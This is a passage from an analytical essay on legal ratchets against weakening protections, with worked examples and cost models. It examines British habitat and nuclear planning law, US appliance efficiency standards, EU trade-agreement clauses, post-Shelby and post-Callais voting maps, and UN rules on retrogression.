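| Who could enforce it | Nobody in court, though a watchdog could advise | The EU | Anyone harmed by a rollback, in a federal appeal court | The EU's trading partners |
| What the government wanted | Faster building | Cheaper and faster nuclear plants | Fewer and weaker standards | Lighter duties on business and farmers |
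| What happened | An amended bill became law | Guidance replaced most of the proposed changes to habitat law | Congress cancelled some recent rules, while most of the department's own rollbacks stalled | The changes went ahead |
| What the one-way rule contributed | It helped to reshape the bill | Probably a good deal, alongside a public campaign | A great deal against the department, nothing against Congress | Little or nothing |

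### Britain's duty to declare

Under section 20 of Britain's Environment Act 2021, a government can still lower environmental protection if it is willing to admit it. A minister who introduces a bill on environmental law must state either that the bill will not reduce the protection that any existing environmental law provides, or that the minister cannot say so but the government wants to proceed anyway. The courts are very unlikely to review what a minister tells Parliament.

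In March 2025 Angela Rayner, then the housing secretary, stated that the Planning and Infrastructure Bill "will not have the effect of reducing the level of environmental protection". *Part 3 of the Planning & Infrastructure Bill* (2025), a barrister's opinion for NatureSpace Partnership, a company that runs a newt conservation scheme, quotes her statement. The bill offered developers a new way to meet their duties towards protected sites and species. Natural England, the government's conservation agency, would write an Environmental Delivery Plan for an area, and developers would pay a levy towards the conservation work the plan set out. In return, they would no longer have to assess or offset the kinds of damage it covered.

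The Office for Environmental Protection, a statutory watchdog, disagreed with Rayner. Its letter of 2 May, *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), concluded that the provisions as drafted "are a regression". Under the Habitats Regulations 2017, which protect the country's most important wildlife sites, an authority may normally approve a project only after establishing that it "will not adversely affect the integrity" of a site. Courts take this to mean that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain. Under the bill, conservation measures needed only to be "likely to be sufficient to outweigh" the harm, and the explanatory notes said that the minister would assume all the measures were fully carried out. If "likely" meant a 60% chance, about four plans in ten would fail to outweigh the harm, even if officials estimated the chances perfectly.

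The bill also let developers damage one place and pay for improvements in another. Suppose two estuaries each have 100 pairs of a rare wading bird. A new port would drive away 40 pairs from the first, and the levy would pay for habitat that attracts 60 more to the second. The total would rise from 200 to 220, so the port could pass the bill's test. Under the existing rules, the port could go ahead only if it had no alternative, it served an overriding public interest, and the compensation kept the whole network of sites coherent. The watchdog warned that, in an extreme case, the bill would allow a developer to destroy a protected site entirely even where alternatives existed.

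Another defect was that a plan would measure harm against a site's condition on the day the plan began, even though a developer might not apply for permission until more than ten years later. If the site had recovered in the meantime, the plan would underestimate the harm and require too little conservation work.

The government published amendments to the Planning and Infrastructure Bill on 17 July. Glenys Stacey, chair of the Office for Environmental Protection, said in *OEP welcomes proposed amendments to the Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025) that they went "a long way" towards meeting the watchdog's concerns, but that the bill would still lower environmental protection in some respects. In November a member of the House of Lords asked why ministers had not made the other statement, which admits a reduction in protection. The minister, Taylor, replied in a written answer, *Planning*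 (2025), that the bill would not reduce "overall levels" of protection.

Rayner's statement refers to the protection provided by "any existing environmental law" and does not include the word "overall". The government was measuring total protection, while the watchdog was looking at each protected site. In the example of the two estuaries, both would be right by their own measure.

The bill became law before the end of the year with its main idea intact. The UK Government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) explains that a single payment now replaces a project's own surveys, assessments and mitigation for whatever a delivery plan covers. The duty to declare did not stop the change, but it probably helped to improve it. The watchdog has a separate power to advise on new environmental law and would no doubt have criticised the bill anyway. But ministers had promised on the bill's first page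 not to reduce protection, so the watchdog could present most of its advice as a way of keeping that promise, which made the advice awkward to ignore. If Rayner had admitted a reduction at the start, there would have been no promise to hold the government to, although the admission might have lost the bill votes in Parliament.

### Nuclear power and a promise to the EU

In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. It made 47 recommendations in November, and the government accepted all of them in principle within days. *GOING NUCLEAR* (2026), a commentary from the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, identifies three that caused most of the controversy. Two would have changed how the Habitats Regulations apply, and the third would have weakened a duty to protect national parks and similar landscapes.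 The government responded in detail on 13 March 2026.

| What the Fingleton review proposed | What the government decided |
|---|---|
| Reword the regulations to exclude hypothetical risks | Guidance |
| Drop the need for like-for-like compensation | Guidance, provided that the network of sites stays coherent |
| Disregard trivial effects, even when combined with other projects | Guidance |
| Let regulators reuse an earlier assessment | Guidance |
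| Consider mitigation at the first stage of an assessment | New legislation |
| Let nuclear developers pay a fixed sum instead of following the usual process | Delivery plans under the 2025 Act, and a separate route for defence sites |
| Remove or constrain the duty to protect landscapes | New legislation, but only to say that developers of major projects need not pay compensation |

Ministers said they would consider legislating if the guidance did not solve the problem. *Government responds to the Fingleton Review*, from CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, says the government had not chosen the most far-reaching options. Conservation groups were relieved but wary. The RSPB's *UK Government steps back from damaging proposals* welcomed the decision to avoid "the worst thing", while the coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link (2026) thought reinterpreting old rules was still "a risky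 path".

Guidance is also a less secure way to loosen a rule, because it cannot change what the Habitats Regulations mean. If officials follow it and approve a project despite a risk that a court considers real, the court can cancel the approval. A developer may therefore still pay for the longer assessment to be safe.

#### Did the habitat rules cause the delays?

The case for change relied heavily on Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction beside the Severn estuary. Its developer, EDF, has been installing underwater speakers to keep fish away from the cooling pipes. Carbonez (2026), in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*, reports that each year the speakers should save fewer than one salmon, fewer than one sea trout, six river lampreys, 18 allis shad and between about 100 and 528 twaite shad. The speakers and two other fish protections will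 together cost EDF more than $926 million.

Dividing the cost by the number of fish saved would greatly overstate the price of each fish, because the cost is for all three protections and the fish are only those saved by the speakers. Still, it seems fair to ask whether the same money would have done more for wildlife elsewhere, as the review argued.

The review's critics and defenders disagree about whether habitat rules delayed the plant. In *Why the Nuclear Regulatory Review Is Flawed* (2026), the Wildlife Trusts accuse the review of making nature a "scapegoat" for the industry's failure to deliver. According to 39 Essex Chambers, the Trusts also complained that the review had not examined the developer's decisions, and CIEEM pointed out that nobody on the taskforce had environmental expertise. Sam Dumitriu of Britain Remade, a group that campaigns for more building, published a detailed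 defence of the review's examples.

The critics have the stronger case on landscapes. The Times reported in February 2026 that the energy department could not name a case in which protected countryside had delayed a nuclear project. The evidence on habitats is mixed, and the government's own response gives several other reasons why building is slow and expensive. Britain started no new plant for twenty-two years after Sizewell B, and most of its skilled nuclear workers retired or left for other jobs. Safety documents had grown too long, and no single body could settle disagreements between regulators. Habitat rules clearly added to the cost of Hinkley Point C, but nobody in this dispute has shown that they were a main cause of its delays. 39 Essex Chambers, which is sympathetic to much of the review, reached a similar view and thought other barriers were much more important.

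#### The treaty or the campaign?

The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed trade between Britain and the EU since Brexit, forbids either side from lowering its environmental protection below its level at the end of 2020 if this affects trade or investment between them. Only the EU could complain if Britain broke this rule. A panel of experts would hear the complaint, and if Britain lost and did not comply, the EU could eventually suspend some of its own obligations.

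Officials apparently worried about this from the start. City AM's *Labour to hold fire on ‘fish disco’ nuclear power reform* cites a November 2025 report that a legal adviser had raised concerns about Britain's "environmental, trade and human rights obligations". In February a leading lawyer said the proposals as they stood would almost certainly breach the agreement, according to a press report that Salisbury CND reposted as *Reeves to tear up ‘bats and newts’ rules despite Brexit deal threat* (2026). The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was then seeking closer economic ties with the EU and had called them "the biggest prize".

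Meanwhile, the campaign was growing. In a joint letter that month, Bennett, McGrady and Speight (2026), who lead the Wildlife Trusts, the National Trust and the RSPB, urged the government to reject all three recommendations and avoid "hugely damaging environmental regression". Many members of Parliament also asked the energy secretary to reject the review's proposals.

The date in the treaty can help separate the two influences. The Habitats Regulations were in force in 2020, so the standstill covers them. The stronger duty to protect landscapes dates from 2023, and before then public bodies only had to "have regard" to them. Britain could therefore have returned to the old wording without falling below its 2020 level. If the treaty alone had mattered, the government should have backed away from the proposed changes on habitats and done everything the review wanted on landscapes.

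The government did the first but not the second. On habitats, it chose guidance for most of the changes. The main exception was for defence sites, where the treaty's national security clause would probably help. On landscapes, it kept the 2023 duty and changed only a narrow point about compensation. The treaty cannot explain that restraint, which more likely reflects the campaign and the shortage of examples. The retreat on habitats fits both explanations, as well as the government's own, that guidance would be quicker than a new law.

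The two influences also worked together. In *Government risks breaking the law over plans to weaken nature protections*, The Wildlife Trusts announced, just before the decision, that they were taking legal advice on whether the plans would break Britain's trade commitments. They could not bring a complaint under the agreement themselves, but the clause gave them an argument that the Treasury had reason to take seriously while it wanted something from the EU. A government with no such hopes might have risked a complaint, because a complainant would also have to prove an effect on trade or investment, which would be difficult for a rule about fish in the Severn.

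### American appliances and the limits of an absolute ban

The American appliance statute's absolute ban on weaker efficiency standards is the strictest of the four rules and the easiest to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) explains that anyone a new rule will harm has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

On 12 May 2025 the Energy Department nevertheless announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, most of them efficiency rules. Its lawyers argued that the ban only stops the department from going below the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo whatever it added later. They also argued that the ban covers only products named in the statute and does not apply to some limits on water use.

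Under the first argument, the ban on weakening standards would protect only the levels set by Congress, which conflicts with the main precedent. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, a federal appeal court held that the department may not weaken a standard once it has published it, even if manufacturers do not yet have to comply. The argument about water is stronger. Another appeal court has said that Congress never let the department regulate the water used by dishwashers and washing machines, and a ban on weakening standards is unlikely to protect a standard that the department had no power to adopt.

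By September 2025 most of the plans were still proposals. Almost a year later, *Senate Bill Would Block Efficiency Standards, Raising Families’ Energy Costs* (2026), a fact sheet from the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which supports the standards, still described 17 rollbacks as proposals in need of a "legal pathway". The ban is the most likely reason for the delay, although the department may also have been short of staff or busy with other rules.

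#### What Congress could do

The ban does not bind Congress, which moved much faster. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each chamber can cancel a recent regulation, and senators cannot block the vote by prolonging debate. In May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled new standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. Another cancelled new rules on certification and labelling (PolicyRisk, 2025).

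These resolutions also act as a ratchet, because once Congress has cancelled a regulation this way, the department may not issue another that is substantially the same unless a later law permits it. A future administration will need an act of Congress to restore the refrigerator standard, just as the present one needs one to remove an older standard.

The shortcut works only for a limited time after an agency issues a rule. For older rules, Congress has to pass an ordinary bill, which usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The House passed one such bill 217 to 190 in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Easing Energy-Efficient Appliance Standards Passes House* (2026). Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate's energy committee, introduced another in August. The Senate was still considering it in mid-September, according to Dalban's *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future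 Energy Efficiency Standards* (2026).

Lee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Energy Efficiency Reform Act of 2026* (2026), would turn the absolute ratchet into a qualified one. The Secretary could weaken a standard after meeting a high burden of proof, showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that this was necessary for one of four purposes: keeping products reliable, safe and affordable; sparing small manufacturers undue burdens; preserving useful features; or preventing an "influx" of foreign competitors. The first three purposes could all apply to a standard that turned out to be a mistake, but the fourth is unrelated to whether the standard was a good one.

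The bill would also make it harder for a later government to tighten standards. A new standard would normally have to save at least 10% of the energy used, and would have to wait until ten years after the last one took effect. The department would no longer have to review its standards regularly. Allowing a standard to be weakened for a good reason, as the bill would, would have been enough to correct the ratchet.

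#### Conceding a case in court

The bill would also cancel the 2023 standards for home gas furnaces and commercial water heaters. These were too old for the quick route through Congress, but gas companies had already challenged them in court. The furnace standard requires models made after 18 December 2028 to turn at least 95% of the energy in their fuel into heat, according to Contracting Business' *Supreme Court Vacates Ruling on 95% Furnace Efficiency Standard*. The older minimum for most furnaces is 80%. A 95% furnace burns about 16% less gas than an 80% furnace to provide the same heat.

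The statute forbids standards that would remove products with distinct "performance characteristics" from the market. The gas companies argued that the older type of furnace has such a characteristic because it works with an ordinary chimney, while the more efficient type often needs new vents. An appeal court rejected this argument by two votes to one in November 2025. The government had defended the standards in that court, but in April 2026 it changed sides and told the Supreme Court that they "rest on a legal error". On 8 June the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) cancelled the appeal court's judgment and, giving no other reason, told that court to reconsider "in light of the position asserted by the Solicitor General", the government's chief advocate.

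Neustater, Welling and Mann note in *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (2026) that both standards stay in force for now. They think the appeal court could reach the same result again, but that this is less likely than before.

The ban on weakening standards may help explain why the government preferred to lose this case, although the ban itself was not at issue. If the department issued a weaker furnace standard, its opponents would sue under the ban. If a court instead rules that the 2023 standard was unlawful from the start, the old minimum returns and the Secretary has not weakened anything. The government may also sincerely believe its new reading of the law. Utility Dive quotes the government as saying that the last four administrations "have adopted alternating positions" on the disputed phrase.

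A court has already removed one standard this way. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeal court, ruled for a group of states that objected to efficiency standards for stoves and ovens. Farah (2026), in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*, reports that the Biden administration had used a fast procedure that didn't let the public comment before the rule became final. The court sent the rule back to a department that no longer wants it. The ban gives an outgoing administration a reason to hurry, but hurrying made this standard vulnerable to legal challenge.

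#### Does a firm ban make compliance cheaper?

Supporters of a firm ban on loosening rules argue that a manufacturer that knows a standard will stay has to spend money on engineers, who may find a cheaper way to comply, instead of on lobbyists to get the standard repealed. Economists call a broader version of this idea the Porter hypothesis, after Michael Porter of Harvard.

Suppose that a standard adds $40 to the cost of an appliance and a firm sells a million a year. For $60 million, the firm could develop a design that halves the extra cost, saving $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years. If s is the chance that the standard survives, and a repeal would come before any savings, the research is worth

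100s − 60

million dollars on average. The firm gains $40 million if the standard is certain to stay, but expects to lose $10 million if there is an even chance of repeal. It should pay for the research only if s is above 60%.

Manufacturers have behaved partly as this argument predicts. Mondaq's *Coalition of US States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* explains that they can get up to five years to prepare for a new standard. They spend heavily during that time, and a company that has already rebuilt its factory has little to gain from letting a competitor sell the old model. Major furnace makers supported the 2023 standard, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project. Walton's *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (2026) reports that when the department proposed new procedures for setting standards in 2026, manufacturers welcomed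 them but asked it not to apply them to standards it had already finalised.

This shows that manufacturers value stability once they have paid to comply, but it does not show that the ban made compliance cheaper. To show that, a researcher would have to compare the cost of meeting standards that companies expected to last with the cost of meeting standards they expected to fall. The ban also did not end the lobbying. In *Statement from AHAM President & CEO Kelly Mariotti* (Mariotti, 2026), the appliance makers' association thanked Lee for the Senate bill, so some of the lobbying moved from the department to Congress.

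The strength of the argument also depends on the product. Canada has required similarly efficient furnaces since 2010, so the technology is well established. Much of the remaining cost comes from fitting new vents to old houses, and furnace makers can reduce that cost only so far. The argument is more convincing for a product such as a refrigerator, where the manufacturer controls nearly everything that affects the cost.

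### The EU and its own promises

The standstill in the Trade and Cooperation Agreement binds the EU as well as Britain, and the EU has made similar promises to other partners. Critics say its recent deregulation breaks these promises. In 2024 and again in 2025, the EU postponed a ban on importing goods such as soy and palm oil from recently cleared forest. It has also narrowed a law that makes large companies check their supply chains for environmental damage and human rights abuses, and moved the wolf to a weaker category of protection.

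The claim is weak under the agreement with Britain. The law on forests dates from 2023 and the one on supply chains from 2024, so repealing both would only return the EU to where it was in 2020. Strict protection of the wolf is much older, and the EU has reduced it since 2020, but a complainant would struggle to show that this affected trade or investment.

Critics have a better argument under CETA, the EU's agreement with Canada, because its clause has no fixed date. The clause describes weakening environmental protection to encourage trade or investment as "inappropriate", and it forbids a party to waive or derogate from its environmental law for that purpose. The European Commission presented the changes to the supply-chain law as a way to make companies more competitive and free up money for investment, which is close to the motive such clauses describe. The EU could reply that it did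 not waive or derogate from the law, but changed it for everyone through its normal legislative process. That reply may well succeed, because CETA's firm prohibition on waivers and derogations is narrower than its general statement about weakening protection.

Even when there is a good legal argument against loosening a rule, a government has to make it. Several exporting countries had asked the EU to delay the forest law, so they had no reason to complain when it did. Canada could ask for a panel of experts under CETA, but the panel could only issue a report, and Canada would gain little from stricter European paperwork. A non-regression clause in a trade agreement works best when loosening a rule gives one side an advantage over the other, and it may have no effect when the trading partner also benefits.

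### Looking for the next easiest route

These cases follow a common pattern. A government usually has several ways to loosen a rule, each with its own cost in time, votes and legal risk. If loosening is worth V to the government and the available routes cost c₁, c₂ and so on, it will go ahead when

V > min(c₁, c₂, …).

A ratchet makes some ways of loosening a rule harder and leaves others unchanged. Suppose an administration would spend up to 10 units of effort to weaken an appliance standard. If it could do so by departmental rule, that would take 4 units, so it would issue one. A ban on weakening standards that way leaves it to go through Congress. A quick resolution against a recent standard might take 6 units, so the standard would still fall. An ordinary bill against an older standard might take 15, so that standard would survive. The American ban therefore protected older standards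 but not recent ones.

A ratchet's effect therefore depends on the easiest route to change that it leaves open. If that route is slow, the ratchet delays the change, as it did with most of the department's rollbacks. If the route allows only a milder change, the ratchet alters the policy, as it did when British ministers turned to guidance. Where nobody is willing to enforce the rule, as in the EU, the original route remains open.

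Some governments have used procedures and institutions that the ratchet does not cover. In July 2026 the Energy Department proposed new steps that it would have to complete before setting any future standard. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents the proposal as a permanent end to costly requirements. A consumer advocate quoted in Walton's *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency requirements* (2026) calls it an "obstacle course". The proposal would leave existing standards unchanged, so the ban on weakening them does not apply, but an unchanged standard has less effect as appliances improve.

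American states may partly make up for this. In *Coalition of US States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects states to adopt their own standards if federal ones disappear, as several did during the first Trump administration. Manufacturers would then face different rules in different places, one reason many of them prefer a national standard. But Lee's bill would forbid states to set their own standard after the federal government revokes one, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project.

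In Britain, attention has moved from the habitat rules to the bodies that apply them. In November 2026 Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, confirmed that the government was reviewing agencies such as Natural England and the Environment Agency. Edie's *Plans to shake up Natural England and Environment Agency spark green backlash* (2026) reports that ministers might abolish them or hand their work to local bodies. Ministers say this would bring decisions closer to the communities affected. The Habitats Regulations could stay unchanged while fewer people check whether developers obey them. The treaty with the EU covers a failure to enforce environmental law effectively, but the EU would have to notice the failure, prove it and show that it affected trade or investment.

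## How much backsliding do ratchets prevent?

The benefit of a ratchet is a retreat that never happened, so nobody can count it directly. If a country bans any weakening of its water law and the law stays strict for thirty years, the ban may deserve the credit, or perhaps no government wanted to weaken the law. Let r₀ be the chance of a harmful retreat without the ratchet, r₁ the chance with it, and H the harm the retreat would do. The ratchet's benefit is then

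(r₀ − r₁) × H.

Researchers can observe r₁ in countries that have the ratchet. To estimate r₀, they need similar places that never had it, or a place that had it and lost it. American voting law comes closest to such a test, because the Supreme Court disabled one ratchet in 2013 and weakened the main remaining protection in 2026.

### Voting maps after 2013

For almost fifty years, Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, the ban on leaving minority voters worse off, required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal permission before changing any election law, including electoral district boundaries. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed permission, which Congress had last updated in 1975. At the time of the ruling, Section 5 covered nine whole states and parts of six others.

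Some scholars expected many districts where black voters choose the winner to disappear. A legislature can break up such a district by spreading its black voters across neighbouring districts with white majorities. The states had their first general opportunity to do this when they redrew their maps after the 2020 census.

Researchers compared the old and new maps for Congress and both chambers of the state legislatures, counting the "minority ability districts" in each. Under criteria drawn from court rulings on Section 5, the candidate whom minority voters prefer must usually win such a district, and must usually get more votes from minority voters than from white voters. The votes of different minority groups count together only if the groups favour the same candidate. Suppose a district has 100 voters, 40 of them from one minority, and 35 of those 40 back the winner. The district qualifies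 if 20 white voters also back the winner, but not if 40 do, because the minority may simply be going along with white voters' choice.

Ballots are secret, so the researchers estimated how each group voted. They applied ecological inference, a standard method in voting cases, to census data and the 2020 presidential results from each precinct.

| Ability districts, before → after | Congress | State senates | State houses | Total |
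|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states that Section 5 had covered, wholly or partly | 56 → 57 | 138 → 136 | 387 → 390 | 581 → 583 |
| 35 other states | 12 → 13 | 82 → 82 | 205 → 192 | 299 → 287 |

The states that had lost the ratchet gained two ability districts, while the others lost twelve. Of the 43 new maps in formerly covered states, 22 kept the same number of these districts, nine had more and twelve had fewer. Only the state house maps of Michigan, Mississippi and North Carolina lost more than one.

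These totals slightly understate what Section 5 would have prevented, because it judged each state's map separately, so a gain in California could not offset a loss in Mississippi. The twelve maps that reduced the number of these districts removed 17 in total, about 3% of the original 581. That is a reasonable upper estimate of how many the ratchet would have saved in statewide maps that round. The totals also combine different groups of voters. In the formerly covered states, the number of districts where black voters had the decisive say fell from 372 to 363, while the number where Hispanic voters had it rose from 105 to 114, probably because the Hispanic population was growing faster.

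About 28% of the maps in formerly covered states removed ability districts, compared with 15% elsewhere. But the formerly covered states had more than four times as many ability districts per map, and so more that could be removed, which makes the difference weak evidence that the ratchet had mattered. These states were also about twice as likely to add ability districts.

One reason so little happened is that legislators generally like the districts that elected them, and by 2020 they were used to the ability districts. Breaking those districts up also seemed to offer little partisan gain. In Congress and the state senates, changes in the number of ability districts had essentially no relation to changes in the number of Democratic seats. In the state houses, the relation was weak and could have been due to chance.

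Another possible reason is Section 2 of the same Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide and was still in force. It was a much less convenient protection because voters had to sue and prove their case, often after the map was already in use. Comparing maps could not measure how many legislatures Section 2 deterred.

Two overlapping protections can each look useless if only one is removed at a time. Suppose that half of all mapmakers would break up a given district if the law let them, that Section 5 would stop 90% of them, and that Section 2 would independently stop 80%. With both in force, the district has a 1% chance of being broken up. Without Section 5 the chance is 10%, and without either it is 50%. If only one mapmaker in twenty wanted to break it up, the figures would be 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The quiet redistricting round after 2020 is consistent with few mapmakers wanting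 to break up such districts, a strong Section 2, or some of each.

### The redrawing of 2025 and 2026

The motive for redrawing congressional maps changed first, when President Trump pressed Republican states in 2025 to redraw theirs before the midterm elections. Texas, Missouri and North Carolina did so. California's voters then overrode their independent commission to add Democratic seats. Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a Harvard law professor, told Votebeat (2026) that this much mid-decade redrawing was unprecedented.

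The Supreme Court changed the law on 29 April 2026 in *Louisiana v. Callais*. After the 2020 census, Louisiana drew one majority-minority district out of six. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* says that voters sued under Section 2 and the legislature added a second such district, which a group of self-described "non-Black voters" then challenged. The Court ruled six to three that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, describes the ruling as narrowing how far states may use race to draw districts. Critics describe a larger change. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that Section 2 now bans only deliberate dilution of minority votes, and Justice Kagan's dissent, quoted by NOTUS, called the ruling part of a "now-completed demolition"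 of the Act.

NPR's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up* (2026) describes the maps Republican states drew before and after the ruling.

| State | Section 5 coverage in 2013 | New map came | Effect on largely black districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Whole state | Before *Callais* | Two black Democratic incumbents in Houston had to compete for one seat |
| North Carolina | Part | Before *Callais* | The 1st District went from about 42% black to 34% |
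| Florida | Part | After | The 20th went from nearly 53% to 45% |
| Louisiana | Whole state | After | One of two majority-black districts disappeared |
| Alabama | Whole state | After | One of two majority-black districts disappeared |
| Tennessee | None | After | The only majority-black district, at 62%, was split three ways |

Texas and North Carolina adopted their maps while the old reading of Section 2 was still in force, so a stronger partisan motive was enough to produce them. Section 5 would probably have blocked or delayed several of these maps, but it would not have protected Memphis, because it did not cover Tennessee in 2013.

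Whether Louisiana and Alabama went backwards also depends on the baseline. Louisiana's second majority-black district resulted from the Section 2 lawsuit, and Alabama's came from a federal court order. Both states lost ground compared with 2024, but they only returned to where they had been under their 2022 maps. Tennessee lost a district compared with either year.

*Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition* (Kenny, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-drawn maps to separate the effect of the law from the effect of partisan motive. Among large numbers of maps drawn with no partisan aim, those that ignored race had only about 1.9 fewer districts in which minority voters could elect their candidate than those that complied with the old reading of the Act. The loss was small because many minority communities live close together, and ordinary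 rules about compact districts avoid splitting them. Maps drawn to give the party in control of each state as many safe seats as possible removed about 13.1 such districts.

Kenny and colleagues call the old law a "protective floor". Their results explain why removing a protection did little after 2020 and may do much more now. The same law made a difference of roughly two districts when nobody wanted to break them up, and perhaps many more when both parties were looking for seats. Kenny and colleagues present the larger figure as what mapmakers could do, not as a forecast. Some states, such as Indiana and South Carolina, have seemed unwilling to go that far.

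The November elections softened the effect. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) reports that the next House will have 60 black members, down from 63, including non-voting members. Retirements and campaigns for other offices explain part of the fall. In Alabama, Shomari Figures kept his seat in a district where a lower court had said candidates preferred by black voters would have "zero chance of winning". High turnout in a very good year for Democrats made his win possible, so it does not show that the district is an ability district, meaning one where such candidates usually win. Further redrawing may follow in the next few years.

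The early optimism about Section 5 therefore lasted about four years. It accurately described the 2020 round, but it relied on a measurement of r₀ taken when few politicians had much to gain from a retreat.

### Making the government explain itself first

Landau's defence of non-retrogression does not depend on how often governments retreat. In the American cases Landau collects, such as those on welfare benefits and deportation, the rule acts as "friction", slowing the removal of a right even in courts with little enthusiasm for that right. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court was openly ambivalent about the warnings police must give suspects, but kept them partly because they had become part of national culture.

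Landau sees it as an advantage that judges don't first have to agree on how valuable the right is. Jeffries and Levinson considered this a way of hiding the real decision, but a court can reasonably ask for a better explanation before forming a view of the policy. The request only delays a government that has a good reason, but a government may give up if it has no reason it is willing to state publicly.

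Friction of this kind is weakest against a determined opponent. Landau was writing while the Court was considering whether to overrule *Roe v. Wade*. It did so in June 2022, despite half a century of reliance on abortion rights. Requiring reasons also has no effect unless some reasons are unacceptable. Tennessee's lawmakers openly said they wanted a partisan advantage when they split Memphis. After *Callais*, a state may put that aim ahead of preserving minority voters' districts, so requiring legislators to state it would not have saved the Memphis district.

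Section 5 was a stronger form of the same idea, because the state had to justify its map before using it and a federal official or court could reject it. Landau's argument is best read as support for such advance checks, at least where people would struggle to recover what they lost.

### Are service reforms safe without a ratchet?

In services trade, Roy and Sauvé see "limited evidence of policy reversal" once governments have enacted reforms and made commitments. The commitments may have prevented reversals, or governments may have kept the reforms even without them.

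The observation alone cannot show how much backsliding ratchets prevent, because it concerns reforms that governments had both enacted and promised to keep, and governments choose what to promise. A ministry that thinks it may want to restore a monopoly will try to exempt that sector from the ratchet, so the sectors a ratchet covers are likely to be those where reversal was already unlikely.

A better test is whether governments reversed reforms when they were free to. GATS let them do this as long as they kept their original promises, yet Roy and Sauvé report that the gap between promised and actual openness has gradually widened since the 1990s. If reversals had been common, the gap should have shrunk or stayed the same. Most service reforms therefore likely last without a ratchet, probably because they are embedded in wider regulation and are hard to undo. There were exceptions, and the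 reversals in Slovakian health insurance and Argentine water were expensive for the firms involved.

A ratchet can also be valuable when no reversal would have happened, because firms act on the risk they perceive. Suppose a foreign company can spend €100 million on a hospital that will bring in €110 million if the market stays open and nothing if it closes. The company should build only if it puts the chance of closure below about 9%. If the true chance is 2% but the company believes it is 15%, a credible ratchet gets the hospital built without ever blocking a law. Exporters in China faced a similar problem until 2001, because the United States renewed normal tariff rates on Chinese goods one year at a time. It never let them lapse, but anyone building a factory for the American market had to consider the possibility.

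Roy and Sauvé cite several studies that found benefits from promises that merely keep a market as open as it already is. Those benefits are as much an argument for a standstill as for a ratchet, because a ratchet adds certainty only about later reforms.

Comparisons in environmental law are rougher. Congress had a quick way to cancel some American appliance standards, and it did so within months. Most of the standards protected by the ban on weakening were still in force a year later. This suggests that the ban prevented a good deal of backsliding, although the protected standards were also older and had more support from manufacturers who had already paid to meet them.

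### What a rare retreat means for the costs

Suppose that a retreat would do harm worth 100 and that a ratchet keeps the country from trying useful reforms worth 5. If the chance of a retreat is 2%, even a perfect ratchet prevents harm worth only 2 on average, so it does more harm than good. If the chance is 30%, it can prevent harm worth 30 on average.

If governments rarely want to reverse reforms, a ratchet will seldom block bad retreats or good corrections. But it still discourages governments from trying some reforms, and the option value lost this way can be large even if no government ever asks to reverse anything. Most services reforms seem to last anyway, so this loss makes a ratchet on untested reforms hard to justify unless investors are unusually nervous.

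The voting maps show the risk of applying this too confidently. In 2022 a legislator could have concluded from the maps just drawn that Section 5 was no longer worth its considerable burden on the states. But by 2026 the incentive to break up districts was much stronger, and Congress would have had to pass a new law to restore the protection. A low rate of retreat is a good argument against a ratchet only if whatever keeps the rate low, such as the cost of undoing a reform, is likely to persist when a government has more to gain from going back.

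## Can exceptions and review clauses lower the cost without emptying the rule?

An exception to a ratchet will let some bad steps back through along with the good ones. Suppose a country's governments ask to take ten steps back. Four are sound corrections that would each bring a benefit of 10, and six are retreats that would each do harm of 10. An absolute ratchet blocks all ten, so it prevents harm of 60 and gives up benefits of 40, for a net value of 20. If an exception admits three of the corrections and one of the retreats, the rule prevents harm of 50 and gives up benefits of 10, which raises its net value to 40. If the exception admits all ten steps, the rule's net value falls to zero.

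Let C be the total value of the corrections and R the total harm of the retreats. If the exception admits a share a of the first and a share b of the second, measured by value, it improves on an absolute ratchet when

aC > bR.

Where a retreat would do permanent harm, R is large, so the exception has to be narrow even if that blocks many sound corrections.

### Making the state give its reasons

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2007) puts the burden of proof on a state that reduces its protection of a treaty right. The state must show that it considered the reduction with great care, that the treaty's rights taken together justify it, and that it made full use of its available resources. If the state pleads a lack of money, the committee considers its level of development, the seriousness of the alleged breach, and whether the country is in recession or faces other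 heavy demands, such as a natural disaster. It also asks whether the state looked for cheaper options and whether it sought or refused foreign help.

For social security, the committee later added six further questions, which Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding Retrogression*, sets out:

- Was there a reasonable justification?
- Did the state examine the alternatives comprehensively?
- Did the people affected genuinely take part in examining the plan and the alternatives?
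- Does the measure discriminate, directly or indirectly?
- Will it do lasting damage to the right, or deprive anyone of the essential minimum?
- Did anyone review it independently at national level?

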